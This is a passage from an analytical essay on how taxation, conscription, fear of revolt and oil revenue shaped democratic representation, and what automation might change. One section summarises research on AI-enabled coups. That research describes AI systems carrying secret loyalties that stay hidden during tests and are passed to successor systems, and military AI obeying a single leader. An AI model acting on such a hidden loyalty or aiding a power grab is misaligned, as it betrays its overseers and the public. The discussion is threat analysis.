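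If taxation makes governments more accountable because people notice the tax, taxes on wages may do more for accountability than taxes on purchases. *Do Indirect Taxes Bite?* (de la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues, 2020) makes this argument and notes that indirect taxes now provide most tax revenue worldwide. Citizens might then watch their government less closely after it replaced income tax with a charge on AI companies' sales, even if they paid that charge through higher prices.

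If people hold leaders accountable for public money because they feel it belongs to them, they might do so even for money that didn't come from their taxes. de la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues tested this in *Owning It* (2022), using laboratory experiments in Ghana and Uganda and a nationally representative survey experiment in Uganda. Participants who felt more strongly that public revenue belonged to them put more pressure on leaders. Simple interventions could also strengthen this feeling about oil and aid money enough that people demanded as much accountability for it as for taxes. Alvarado et al. think that ownership may explain the apparent effect of taxation in earlier experiments, and designed a study in rural Peruvian villages to test this.

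ICTD, a research center on taxation in developing countries, describes the evidence for a "participation dividend" from taxation as considerable. The Ghana and Uganda results suggest that this is too generous. Taxation can prompt people to demand more from a government, as it did in Kananga, but people sometimes demand just as much without it. Citizens of an automated state might well insist on a say over AI revenue if they believed it belonged to them. The fiscal contract also depends on the government having a reason to listen, which a petition experiment can't test.

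### Taxed but not represented

Many historical cases fit the theory poorly. Russia began collecting a poll tax from male peasants and townspeople in 1724, under Peter the Great, but its first elected national parliament did not meet until 1906. The state needed the money, but serfs could not legally leave their landlords, and the state could use soldiers against those who rebelled. In Clark and colleagues' terms, the serfs were in the same position as East Germans behind the Wall.

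Representation also did not extend to everyone who paid taxes. An English law of 1430 restricted the vote in county elections to men whose freehold land was worth at least forty shillings a year. In the eighteenth century, Britain collected much of its revenue through taxes on everyday goods such as beer, salt and candles. Poor households paid these taxes and could not easily avoid them, but most had no vote. Bates and Lien's model fits this outcome fairly well, since it gives the most influence to people whose wealth can escape taxation. But early parliaments are poor evidence that a state grants ordinary people the vote because it needs their money.

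Deborah Boucoyannis disputes the accepted view that representation emerged where rulers were weak. In *No Taxation of Elites, No Representation* (2015), she argues that it emerged where the state was already strong. In her account, representation began as a legal obligation that rulers imposed, and people came to treat it as a right only later.

This conflicts with Levi's claim that English kings conceded more because their bargaining position was weaker. The two accounts may describe different kinds of strength. A king could be strong enough to make powerful subjects attend an assembly but still find it too expensive to tax them without their agreement. If he could not make them attend, there would have been no assembly to bargain in.

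Boucoyannis (2013) also rejects the claim that taxation won representation in the American Revolution, the most famous case of people demanding representation in return for taxes. *Taxation and the Coercive Origins of Consent and Representation* points out that the colonists gained representation by overthrowing British rule and then drawing on existing institutions, not by withholding taxes until Britain granted it. Taxation still mattered, because the dispute over it helped start the rebellion. But the colonists won by fighting, and a population facing automated weapons might not be able to.

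If representation grew out of rulers' power over elites, as Boucoyannis argues, an automated state does not endanger it simply by becoming stronger. A government too weak to tax its richest companies or make them disclose their accounts would be more worrying, because it would have lost the power over elites that early parliaments required. A government could also have that power but no reason to share it. Medieval rulers called assemblies because they wanted money and cooperation from the people who attended, and a state that owned its machines might want neither.

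## Did the need for soldiers and the fear of revolt secure the vote?

Bargaining over taxes helps explain why merchants and landowners gained a say in government. It explains much less about men who owned almost nothing, most of whom got the vote in Western Europe between 1848 and 1918. Scholars have offered two main reasons why elites gave them the vote: elites needed these men to fight wars and feared they would revolt. Armed machines could remove both reasons by fighting wars and putting down revolts.

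### Votes for soldiers

In *Military Organization and Society* (1954), the sociologist Stanislav Andreski proposed the *military participation ratio*, the share of a population that a state uses for military purposes. A kingdom of a million people has a ratio of 0.5 percent if it fights with 5,000 knights and retainers, and 10 percent if it puts 100,000 people in uniform. Andreski argued that a high ratio tends to reduce inequality, because a ruling class that depends on so many armed people has to treat them better. But better treatment doesn't have to include elections.

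In *Forged Through Fire* (2016), John Ferejohn and Frances Rosenbluth argue that elites shared power when they needed ordinary people to fight, and that popular government tended to collapse once elites no longer needed citizens for defense. European history offers some support. Von Knebel notes that European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars, perhaps because the vote was the most credible reward a government could offer people for risking their lives.

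Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, collected data on thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000 to study why governments came to need so many soldiers. Before railways, an army had to live largely off the land it marched through, and Napoleon's troops moved fast partly because they would have starved if they had stayed put. Trains could supply millions of men. Great powers at war had on average 1.7 percent of their people in uniform in the nineteenth century and 3.4 percent in the twentieth, when the highest figure was 16 percent.

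The increase in mobilization came after 1859, when France first made major use of railways in a war. Onorato and colleagues found no similar jump after the French Revolution, which many scholars credit with creating the citizen army. After 1970, mobilization fell back to roughly its level before the railways. They attribute the fall to guided missiles and other precision weapons, but the evidence for this is weaker because great powers fought in few wars after 1970.

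If conscription won men the vote, the vote should have come soon after conscription. The conscription dates below come from Onorato and colleagues, who count conscription as universal once property owners have no special exemption and nobody can pay a substitute.

| Country | Conscription became universal | Nearly all men could vote in national elections |
|---|---|---|
| Prussia, later Germany | 1813 | 1871 |
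| Austria | 1868 | 1907 |
| Japan | 1873 | 1925 |
| France | 1793–94, then 1905 | 1848 |
| Italy | 1907 | 1912 |
| United Kingdom | 1916 | 1918 |

Britain and Italy fit the theory well. Britain's 1918 law let nearly all men vote at 21 and lowered the age to 19 for those who had served in the war. Italy's 1912 law let men vote at 21 if they could read or had done military service, and at 30 otherwise. But Germany, Austria and Japan drafted men for decades before most of them could vote. Black Americans fought in both world wars, yet most of those in the South could not vote until after the Voting Rights Act of 1965.

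Governments could also find soldiers without offering anyone a vote. About half of the Dutch army in the seventeenth century was foreign, and in several battles late in the Thirty Years War, foreigners made up more than four fifths of Sweden's troops. Rulers who relied on their own people could win them over in other ways. In an abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars* (2017), the economists Alberto Alesina, Bryony Reich and Alessandro Riboni argue that elites who needed mass armies provided public goods, took less for themselves and promoted a shared national identity. An elite gives up much less power by teaching patriotism in schools than by holding elections. The need for soldiers gave people leverage, but they did not always gain the vote from it.

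### Why a promise of money was not enough

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) tried to explain why elites that feared a revolt gave up power instead of paying people to go home. They argue that the danger of revolt usually passes. When a slump or a lost war brings crowds into the streets, the elite promises them a larger share of the country's income, but it has no reason to keep paying once they have gone home. The crowds know this in advance, so they don't believe the promise.

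Suppose a country has a yearly income of 100, of which the masses receive 30. A revolt would permanently destroy part of the economy but leave them with 40 a year. The elite can offer to raise the masses' income to 45, either by paying them directly or by letting them vote on taxes. The danger of revolt will last one year and not return for the rest of the decade.

| What the masses do | Income in the first year | Income in each later year | Total over ten years |
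|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the payment | 45 | 30 | 315 |
| Revolt | 40 | 40 | 400 |
| Accept the vote | 45 | 45 | 450 |

The payment makes the masses better off for only one year than a revolt would, while the vote makes them better off for all ten because they can set taxes in later years themselves. The vote costs the elite far more than a single payment, but in Acemoglu and Robinson's model a revolution would leave the elite with nothing. The new voters also don't take everything, because very high taxes would drive people to produce at home, where the state can't tax their output.

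The model implies, surprisingly, that people who can threaten a revolt often may be less likely to get the vote, because the elite has to keep paying them, which makes its promises believable. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, built a welfare state while Britain and France extended the vote. Their later paper, *Why did the West Extend the Franchise? A Correction* (2018), amended the original analysis. According to *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020), the amendment concerned the proposition that contains this result, so the explanation of Germany is less secure than the basic point about promises.

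Elites can sometimes make a lasting concession without giving up power. South Korea redistributed half its farmland under a 1949 reform, and Taiwan redistributed about a quarter between 1949 and 1953. Both governments feared communist revolution, and the countries became democracies only much later. A farm is harder to take back than a welfare payment, because its new owner lives on it and can defend it.

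Granting the vote, too, is a believable promise only if the elite can't easily take it back. Acemoglu and Robinson assume it can't, because people become hard to exclude once they have organized parties. France shows that this assumption can fail. Almost all Frenchmen got the vote in 1848, but a law of 1850 took it from 2.8 million of them, and the next year Louis Napoleon seized power in a coup. He needed soldiers to do it. If machines could have replaced them, the vote would have been a weaker promise from the start, because an elite that can cancel an election as easily as a welfare payment gives nothing lasting when it grants the vote.

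### Did elites act out of fear?

British reform often followed unrest. In 1831 the prime minister, Earl Grey, told Parliament that he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution". His Reform Act of 1832 increased the electorate to 813,000, but some 23 million people still had no vote. During the 1850s Lord John Russell tried to extend the vote to better-off workers, but most of the House of Commons saw no need for it. Then the economy turned down sharply, and in July 1866 there were riots in Hyde Park. The following year Parliament passed a second Reform Act, which raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million.

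Grey's speech is weak evidence by itself, since a minister who wants a reform has reason to warn of something worse. The failed attempts of the 1850s are stronger evidence, because Parliament turned down reform in calm years and accepted it after riots. Party competition may also have played a part, because each party hoped to win over the new voters. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that such competition and changing values contributed, especially to votes for women, but think fear of revolution was the main reason poorer men got the vote.

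Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, looked for the same pattern across Europe between 1820 and 1938. Nobody can directly observe how much a government fears revolt, so they used revolutions in other countries as an indirect measure. An uprising in Paris might encourage radicals in Copenhagen and frighten the Danish king, even if nothing had changed in Denmark. In March 1848, a month after the revolution in France, the king announced that he would broaden the franchise.

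Aidt and Jensen found that one additional revolutionary event abroad was associated with an increase of about two percentage points in the share of men who could vote, and with 75 percent higher odds of a suffrage reform. If a country had about a 5 percent chance of reform in an ordinary year, that would raise the chance to about 8 percent. The effect on the franchise grew to around 30 percentage points in the long run.

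Liberal ideas could have spread along the same routes as news of revolutions and caused both the revolts and the reforms. Aidt and Jensen therefore allowed for each country's national income, education, city growth and number of prominent liberal writers, and the result held. They calculated that unmeasured factors would need to be 2.5 to 5.9 times as important as the measured ones to explain the whole result. This is good evidence that fear of revolt mattered, though it can't rule out every other cause. They also found some evidence that war led to suffrage reform, so the military explanation may be partly right too.

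Unrest did not always bring reform. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* lists Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands among the countries that reformed after the revolutions of 1848. But it also quotes a critic who points out that large demonstrations often produced no obvious reform. In Britain, for example, the Chartists, who wanted votes for all men, gathered in London in April 1848. The government met them with troops and tens of thousands of special constables, and the movement won no reforms.

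Von Knebel doubts that fear of revolt drove the rise of democracy, because countries with many guns in private hands are not noticeably more democratic. Libyans had about 15.5 guns per 100 people in 2007, yet they needed NATO's air power to bring down Muammar Gaddafi in 2011. But even a revolt that would fail can frighten a government, because suppressing it would be expensive, and the crowds that worried European governments in 1848 did not depend on widespread gun ownership. The Libyan case does show how much the outcome of a revolt depends on the government's weapons.

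### Stronger motive, weaker means

Automation would change both what people could gain from a revolt and what they could lose. A simplified, one-year version of Acemoglu and Robinson's model shows how the two changes interact. Total income is again 100. A revolt destroys a fraction *m* of it and gives the masses the rest, so they gain from revolting if 100 × (1 − *m*) is more than they already have.

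| Situation | Masses' present income | *m* | Income after a revolt | Does revolt pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human security forces | 30 | 0.60 | 40 | Yes |
| Automated security forces | 30 | 0.75 | 25 | No |
| Automated forces, and most people have lost their jobs | 5 | 0.75 | 25 | Yes |
| The same, with much stronger forces | 5 | 0.96 | 4 | No |

In the top row, the elite has to concede something. Automated security forces remove that pressure by making a revolt more destructive. But if automation also cuts the masses' income to 5, they have so little to lose that a revolt would again leave them better off unless *m* exceeds 0.95. Automation therefore increases their motive to revolt while reducing their means, and the result depends on which changes faster. An elite that automated its police before its factories would face less danger than one that automated its factories first.

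Even where the masses would gain from a revolt, the elite might be able to prevent it with a small concession. With human forces, the elite has to raise the masses' income from 30 to 40, which costs 10. If the masses instead earn 5 and *m* is 0.9, a revolt would give them 10, so an extra payment of 5 is enough to make it pointless. Strong forces and a modest welfare system could therefore prevent a revolt at a lower cost than democracy would.

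This simple version covers only one year, so it can't distinguish a payment from a vote. It keeps total income at 100, although full automation might greatly increase it. It also treats the masses as one person, while real protesters have to find each other and risk being the only ones to turn up.

Above all, the example assumes that every revolt succeeds. Suppose the masses earn 5, *m* is 0.75 and a failed revolt leaves them with nothing. A victory would give them 25, so revolt would be worthwhile only if their chance of winning were better than one in five. If machines made defeat almost certain, revolt would not be a sensible choice however poor the masses were, though desperate people might still attempt it.

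In Aidt and Jensen's version of the model, the elite can either concede to a revolt or repress it. Repression always works, so elites extend the vote only if repression would cost them more than everything they expect to lose under democracy. Suppose democracy would cost them 10 a year, and they value income a year away at 90 percent of income now. Their total loss is then worth 100 today. They would extend the vote if repression cost 120, but repress if it cost 20. Cheap automated policing could therefore keep people from getting the vote even if they had more reason to revolt than ever.

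Rebels might get better weapons too. Von Knebel cites a forecast that fully autonomous weapons will become widely available outside governments within about two decades. If so, governments might still have to appease their citizens. But criminals and terrorists would have access to the same weapons, which would give governments a reason to increase surveillance that the public would support.

### Democracies without a draft

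Several countries have already stopped relying on mass armies, so part of the military explanation can be tested. Britain ended conscription in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and neither took the vote away from the men it no longer drafted. The American case is especially clear because the Twenty-sixth Amendment had lowered the voting age to 18 only in 1971, after a campaign arguing that people old enough to fight were old enough to vote. Eighteen-year-olds kept the vote after the draft ended.

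Costa Rica abolished its army after a civil war in 1948 and has remained a democracy. Democracy also spread to many more countries from the mid-1970s, as great powers were moving away from mass armies. People have not needed conscription to keep the vote, even if it helped them win it.

Ending the draft is still a much milder change than full automation. A government with a professional army needs fewer citizens as soldiers, but its soldiers are still citizens and can refuse orders. Conscripts may be more reluctant to fire on a crowd, since they come from a wider range of families and many never wanted to serve. But professionals also have relatives and consciences, and they could go to prison if they obey an illegal order and the ruler falls.

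South Korea showed how much soldiers' cooperation can matter in an established democracy. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The commander of the special forces later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag lawmakers out, which Yoon denied. The troops did not remove them. Inside, 190 lawmakers voted unanimously to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it. The legislature had the legal power to stop him, but could use it only because the troops did not prevent the vote.

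Refusal works only if enough soldiers refuse, because a ruler can use part of the army while the rest stands aside. In 1989 Xu Qinxian, a Chinese general, declined to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The government removed him, and other units carried out the crackdown. Soldiers could still refuse orders after conscription ended, so the survival of American and British democracy since then is little evidence of what would happen if machines replaced soldiers.

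### Coups without conspirators

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider how a small group could use AI to seize power. Leaders who attempt a coup today need help from many people. They have to recruit officers, any of whom might warn the government, and then rely on soldiers and officials to carry out the plan. AI systems could replace much of that help. The three researchers identify several ways in which this might go wrong:

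- A head of state could have military systems built to obey him personally, so that nobody further down could refuse an illegal order.
- Someone at an AI company could train a system to have a secret loyalty. It would behave normally in tests, enter service in the army or a ministry, and help its real master when the time came. If AI systems designed their successors, they might pass the loyalty on.
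- A few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to plan a coup, break into computers or design weapons, while everyone who might stop them had to manage with weaker AI.

A coup of this kind would not require AI to do most of the work in the economy, unlike the gradual loss of leverage that other writers describe. People could lose the vote while they still had jobs and paid taxes. Building military AI to refuse illegal commands would help only if nobody could secretly change it. The argument rests on what such systems could do, because there has been no AI-enabled coup to study.

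Partial automation of the military might be enough for a coup to succeed. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh argued that the outcome of a military coup depends largely on what soldiers expect one another to do. Most want to avoid fighting their colleagues, so they join the side that seems likely to win. If a few automated units seized the parliament and the broadcasters, the coup could look unstoppable, and human soldiers elsewhere might go along with it. But they might also be more willing to resist if they would be shooting at machines rather than fellow soldiers.

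### Armies still need people

No country is close to having an army of machines. Von Knebel writes that automated weapons are already well on their way to being introduced, and cites their use in Gaza. But the system used there, which +972 magazine identified in 2024 as Lavender, marked people as possible targets for Israeli officers to approve. It did part of the work of intelligence analysts, and human crews still carried out the strikes.

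Von Knebel expects drones to reduce the need for military personnel but not to replace them entirely in the near term. He cites two sources for this, from 2010 and 2014, which predate most of the relevant technology. What governments have done since then is better evidence. Ukraine uses drones on an enormous scale, yet in 2024 it lowered the minimum age for drafting men from 27 to 25. Germany suspended conscription in 2011, but since January 2026 it has required men turning 18 to complete a questionnaire about military service, as part of a plan to recruit tens of thousands more soldiers.

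These examples concern wars against other states. Controlling a state's own population is in some ways harder to automate. A drone can kill a protester, but it can't search a house, guard a ministry for a month or take a thousand people into custody. Rulers still need human police for that work, although better surveillance could let them use fewer.

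## What has oil revenue done to democracies?

An oil field can pay for a government while employing very few people, so rulers who control one can do without much of the taxes and labor that citizens usually supply. Oil states are therefore the best available evidence of what happens to democratic checks when a government stops needing its people's work.

The theory of the rentier state began with a 1970 essay on Iran by the economist Hossein Mahdavy. Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse* traces later work to a remark near the end of the essay that a government with enough oil income doesn't have to tax its people and can afford to bribe pressure groups and coerce dissidents. Other writers reversed a slogan of the American Revolution and spoke of "no representation without taxation".

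The *political resource curse* is the claim that revenue from oil or minerals makes a country less democratic or keeps it undemocratic. These are separate claims, since someone can believe that oil money has prevented elections in Saudi Arabia and still doubt that it could end elections in Norway. The first claim, that oil can break existing checks, is the one that matters for countries that are already democracies. Researchers have more often studied whether oil keeps dictators in power, because the theory developed from studies of the Middle East, which had few democracies.

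### Does oil keep dictators in power?

Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) was the first statistical test of that question across many countries. Using data on 157 countries from 1966 to 1997, Ross compared each country's fuel exports, as a share of national income, with its democracy score five years later. Countries with a larger share scored lower, even after he allowed for income and religion.

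His measure of oil wealth, oil exports as a share of national income, was flawed because it made poor countries look richer in oil. If two countries each export $5 billion of oil, but one has a national income of $20 billion and the other $500 billion, oil exports come to 25 percent of income in the first and 1 percent in the second. Poor countries are less often democratic anyway, so the measure could link oil to a lack of democracy even if oil wasn't the cause.

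Ross's data also had large gaps, and he dropped any observation with a missing number, which removed 42 of the 157 countries. Lall, in *The Missing Dimension of the Political Resource Curse Debate*, points out that dictatorships publish fewer statistics than democracies, so dropping incomplete observations distorts the sample. He instead used a standard technique that estimates each missing number several times from the other data on the country and carries the uncertainty in those estimates into the result. This restored many dictatorships with little oil, which count against the theory. The effect of oil fell to less than a quarter of its original size, and was indistinguishable from zero once Lall allowed for differences between regions.

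Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo made the best-known attack on the theory in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They gathered data going back to 1800 and compared each country with itself over time. For example, they asked whether Venezuela became less democratic when its oil income rose, not whether it was less democratic than Sweden. This removes the influence of anything permanent about a country, such as its colonial history. They found no resource curse, and when they looked individually at 53 states that relied on resources, they concluded that at most eight had suffered from one.

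Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed the same data and argued that most of those two centuries contain no useful information. No country produced as much as $100 of oil per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949, compared with 49 in 2006. Until the 1970s, a handful of foreign companies kept most of the profit. Governments then seized the companies' assets or forced them to accept worse contracts, and nationalizations peaked between 1973 and 1976.

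The pattern changed at about that point. Between 1940 and 1980, dictatorships with and without oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, dictatorships without oil did so at more than twice the rate of those with it, and at five times the rate if oil states are defined as countries producing at least $500 of oil per person. Andersen and Ross also objected to how Haber and Menaldo had judged the 53 states. Most of these states did become more democratic, but countries without oil democratized further and faster.

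Lall provided an outside check on Ross, who was defending his own theory. He found that Haber and Menaldo's main analysis had left out 33 oil-producing autocracies, including every major producer that had never democratized. After he filled in the missing data, the evidence that oil might help democracy disappeared, while the harmful effect after 1980 remained. There is little reason to suspect Lall of favoring Ross, because the same method had undermined Ross's first study.

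Oil income and dictatorship could still be correlated without one causing the other. Kristopher Ramsay tested for a causal effect in 2011 by studying natural disasters. A hurricane that shuts oil rigs in one region raises the world price, so producers elsewhere earn more for reasons unrelated to their own politics. Among 48 producers between 1968 and 2002, countries that earned more in this way became less democratic. Haber and Menaldo replied that the largest exporters respond to such shocks by pumping more oil to steady the price, so the result may partly reflect characteristics particular to large exporters.

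Smith and Waldner argue that the oil curse is almost entirely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Latin America's oil producers became democracies, and so did Indonesia. Small Gulf states such as Qatar might not exist as separate countries without oil and foreign protection, yet each counts in the statistics as another rich autocracy. When Smith and Waldner corrected for this, they found no curse. Their argument makes it risky to apply lessons from the Gulf elsewhere.

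Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, studied 36 countries whose oil production per person had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 were more democratic. That count overstates the effect of falling production, because democracy was spreading in most of the world during these decades. Relative to the trend among oil producers in the same years, democracy scores rose by about 9 points out of 100 within 15 years, and by about 13 points in countries whose production peaked after 1980.

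The sequence of events fits rentier-state theory. Government revenue began to fall a year after production peaked and was lower by about 10 percent of GDP after a decade. Pro-democracy protests increased over the first six or seven years, and elections became more competitive, but these countries remained much less democratic than countries without oil. Countries whose production peaked after 1980 had been falling further behind the rest of the world in democracy, and the decline in production mostly stopped that.

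### Does oil break democracies?

In *The Political Resource Curse*, Wiens, Poast and Clark (2014) argue that rentier-state theory, properly read, makes no prediction about existing democracies. If oil works by removing the pressure that would have forced a ruler to accept a parliament, it should not have this effect where a parliament already exists. They tested this with data on 166 countries from 1816 to 2006, which include 121 changes from autocracy to democracy and 72 in the other direction. In their model, a country's chance of being a democracy depends on whether it was one the year before and on its income from oil, gas, coal and metals as a share of GDP. The model allows the effect of resource income to differ between democracies and autocracies.

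According to the estimates, if an autocracy has a 5 percent chance of becoming a democracy next year, a rise in resource income from 5 to 15 percent of GDP would lower that chance to about 3 percent. For a democracy with a 98 percent chance of surviving the year, the same rise would lower that chance by about 0.05 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

This is reassuring for democracies with a moderate amount of oil. But every country that Wiens and colleagues classed as highly dependent on resources was an autocracy, so their result for a democracy living mainly on resource income is an extrapolation. Their data also include many decades in which foreign companies took most of the oil profits, which could hide a danger that appeared only after governments took control of the oil.

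In *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, Masi and Ricciuti (2019) compared each of 12 developing countries with a weighted average of countries that had found no giant oil fields. They chose the weights so that the average matched the country's income, schooling, trade and democracy score in earlier years. For India, the average is 52 percent Japan and 43 percent Costa Rica. If India's democracy score diverges from this average after the year in which Indian oil discoveries peaked, oil is a possible reason.

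On average, democracy scores ended up 8 percent below those of the twins. India and Colombia, the only two countries that had been highly democratic beforehand, showed no significant effect. Most of the oil money is still to come when discoveries peak, well before production does, so the lower scores are compatible with democracy improving once production declines.

The twins are not always convincing. Brazil's twin was 83 percent Portugal, where officers overthrew the dictatorship in 1974, a year before Brazil's discoveries peaked. Brazil fell behind its twin in the next few years, but the gap may mostly reflect the upheaval in Portugal rather than Brazil's oil. India and Colombia are also weak tests of a democracy that lives on rents. Before their discoveries peaked, resource rents were about 2 percent of GDP in India and 7 percent in Colombia, and both governments continued to depend on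 taxpayers.

The main evidence that oil endangers existing democracies comes from Ross's book *The Oil Curse* (2012), which found that democracies with more oil income per person broke down more often between 1960 and 2006. Lall repeated the analysis with the missing data filled in and got nearly the same result. His estimates imply that if a democracy has a 2 percent chance of failing in a given year, a similar one with ten times the oil income has a chance of about 2.6 percent. The figure is about 3.5 percent for the years after 1980, while there was no clear effect before then.

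Ross thought oil put poor democracies in more danger because their institutions are weaker and their citizens are easier to buy off. Rich democracies may be safe from oil, but these data can't establish it. The effect is statistically significant only in countries with an income below $5,000 per person, but the estimate for richer democracies is slightly larger. It is not significant because so few of them failed that the estimate is very imprecise. Ten times the oil income could do anything from cutting their odds of failure by two fifths to tripling them.

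Kevin Morrison reached a third conclusion in 2009, that non-tax revenue makes both dictatorships and democracies more stable because it lets governments satisfy whoever might overthrow them. Gaps in the data forced him to discard 79 percent of his observations, including moves toward autocracy in 60 oil-producing countries. When Lall filled the gaps, revenue from state-owned companies, much of it from oil, appeared to make democracies less stable, though the result reached only the weakest level of statistical significance that researchers normally report.

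| Study | Countries and years | Effect of oil or similar revenue on existing democracies | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morrison (2009) | 184, 1960–2002 | Stabilizes them | Most observations discarded |
| Ross (2012) | 174, 1960–2006 | Makes failure more likely after 1980 | Too few failures among rich democracies |
| Wiens and colleagues | 166, 1816–2006 | None | No highly dependent democracies |
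| Masi and Ricciuti | 12, up to 2014 | None in India or Colombia | Neither lived on oil |

These studies give some reason to think that oil money has weakened poor democracies since 1980. They show no sign that it has made rich ones collapse, but rich democracies seldom collapse, and hardly any country has been a democracy while getting most of its income from oil.

### What the money lets a ruler do

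Oil revenue could harm democracy in several ways. The oldest explanation is that low taxes weaken the fiscal contract.

A ruler with oil money can use patronage to influence individuals, giving them government jobs, contracts and cheap loans, and taking these away from anyone who joins the opposition. Rivals can't match the offer because the ruler controls the money.

Oil revenue can also make repression less damaging to a ruler's finances. In a model by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith, a ruler who fears revolt can either give people more of what they want or suppress the things that help them organize, such as a free press, open communications and the right to meet. People need many of the same things to do business, so suppression also hurts the economy.

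Suppose people's work produces 100 a year and the government takes 30 percent of it. If closing newspapers and blocking telephone networks reduces output to 80, revenue falls from 30 to 24. A government that gets the same 30 from an oil field loses no revenue. In this model, rulers who rely on taxes tend to respond to a threat with concessions, while those who rely on oil or foreign aid tend to suppress it.

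Jacqueline DeMeritt and Joseph Young made a related argument about state violence in *A political economy of human rights* (2013). A state that depends on taxes loses income when it kills, jails or terrorizes taxpayers, but a state that depends on oil does not. They found that states relying more on oil abused their citizens more. The results of Andersen and colleagues are less consistent with this argument. State violence did not change in the first years after oil production peaked, although revenue was already falling, and it dropped only after about ten years. Governments may keep their police forces long after the oil revenue that built them starts to fall, or the link between revenue and violence may be weaker than the theory implies.

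Unlike a dictator, an elected government has legislators who must approve its budget and auditors who examine its contracts. Ross suggests that oil helps whoever is in office, so it preserves dictatorships but can weaken democracies. Low taxes and high spending can make a president popular enough to get away with weakening the courts and the legislature. Oil also makes office more valuable, so leaders have more to lose by leaving. Neither process requires voters to dislike democracy, since they may simply like the president who is spending the money.

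### How oil could protect a democracy

Thad Dunning argued in *Crude Democracy* (2008) that oil can also make democracy safer. He began with Acemoglu and Robinson's point that the rich may turn against democracy, and even support a coup, if they expect voters to tax them heavily. Oil revenue lets an elected government pay for schools and pensions without taxing the rich heavily, which gives them less reason to oppose democracy.

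Suppose voters would tax the rich 20 a year, and supporting a coup would cost the rich the equivalent of 12 a year. The rich would gain by supporting the coup. If oil pays for most public spending and the tax falls to 5, the coup would cost them more than it saves, so they do better by leaving the elected government alone.

But whoever seizes the government also seizes the oil. The coup becomes worthwhile again if it would bring the rich more than 7 a year in oil money. Dunning accepted that oil can either protect or endanger democracy. He expected it to protect democracy mainly in countries where private wealth outside the oil industry is very unequal, so that the rich have much to fear from voters, and where oil does not dominate the economy.

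Latin America fits that description. In Ross's 2012 data, dictatorships with more oil were more likely to democratize in Latin America but less likely to do so elsewhere. Lall got the same result after filling in missing data. This supports Dunning, though Latin America differs from the Middle East in many other ways, including its much longer experience of elections.

### Norway and Venezuela

Norway is the usual example of a democracy that escaped the oil curse. All its adults had been able to vote since 1913, long before oil companies made the first big discovery, the Ekofisk field, in 1969. The government takes 78 percent of oil companies' profits and invests its oil income abroad through a national fund. Under a 2001 rule, ministers should normally spend no more of the fund each year than its expected return, which they now estimate at 3 percent.

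Wiens and colleagues attribute the success of Norway, Britain, Canada and the United States to institutions that predated the oil money and already let citizens watch what ministers did with it. But Norway also kept depending on its people. Norwegians pay high income and consumption taxes, most adults work, and both men and women are liable for military service. The government saved most of the oil money, so it still needed taxpayers. Norway is therefore a good model for handling a windfall, but its democracy never had to survive its citizens losing their economic importance.

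Venezuela relied more heavily on oil. In 1958, after a revolt drove out the dictator Marcos Pérez Jiménez, three parties signed a pact to respect election results and share government posts. The democracy they founded lasted four decades, during which the military took power in Brazil, Argentina, Uruguay and Chile. The political scientist Terry Lynn Karl, whose work Smith and Waldner discuss, argued that oil made this democracy stable. Governments could spend on workers, farmers and the middle class without taking much from the rich, as Dunning's theory would predict.

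The arrangement depended on continued oil revenue. Oil prices fell in the 1980s, and in 1989 a rise in fuel prices and bus fares set off riots in which soldiers killed hundreds of people. Hugo Chávez, an army officer, led a failed coup in 1992 and won the presidential election in 1998. In December 2002, managers and workers at the state oil company went on strike to force him out. The strike crippled production for two months, but Chávez outlasted it and dismissed about 18,000 employees.

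Oil prices then rose steeply, and Chávez spent heavily on clinics, food and other programs for the poor. In 2004 his allies in the legislature enlarged the Supreme Court from 20 judges to 32 and filled the new seats with supporters. In 2015, when his successor, Nicolás Maduro, was president, the opposition won the legislature, and the court then blocked its laws. In 2024 the authorities declared Maduro re-elected without publishing detailed results. The opposition had collected copies of the tally sheets, which showed him losing by a wide margin.

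Both sides of the dispute can cite this history. Oil money helped hold Venezuela's democracy together, a shortage of it discredited the governing parties, and its return helped Chávez dismantle the checks on his power. But his supporters also had real grievances, and many democracies without oil have elected leaders who attacked the courts. The strike is the clearest evidence about workers' leverage. The state depended on oil workers more than on any other employees, but their strike failed because Chávez was willing to accept the damage and replace them.

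### Generous and greedy dictators

Rulers who don't need their citizens' work vary in how they treat them. Eibl and Hertog's *From Rents to Welfare* (2023) compares Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which each received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year in resource rents between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, the death rate among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, it fell from 263 to 109, which was still above the average for sub-Saharan Africa. President Teodoro Obiang's circle kept most of the oil money, and most people remained extremely poor.

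Theories of oil states can explain either country but not both. Rentier-state theory predicts that rulers will buy citizens' support with welfare. Models like Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's predict that rulers will neglect their citizens, because healthy and educated people don't add to an oil ruler's income and may organize against him.

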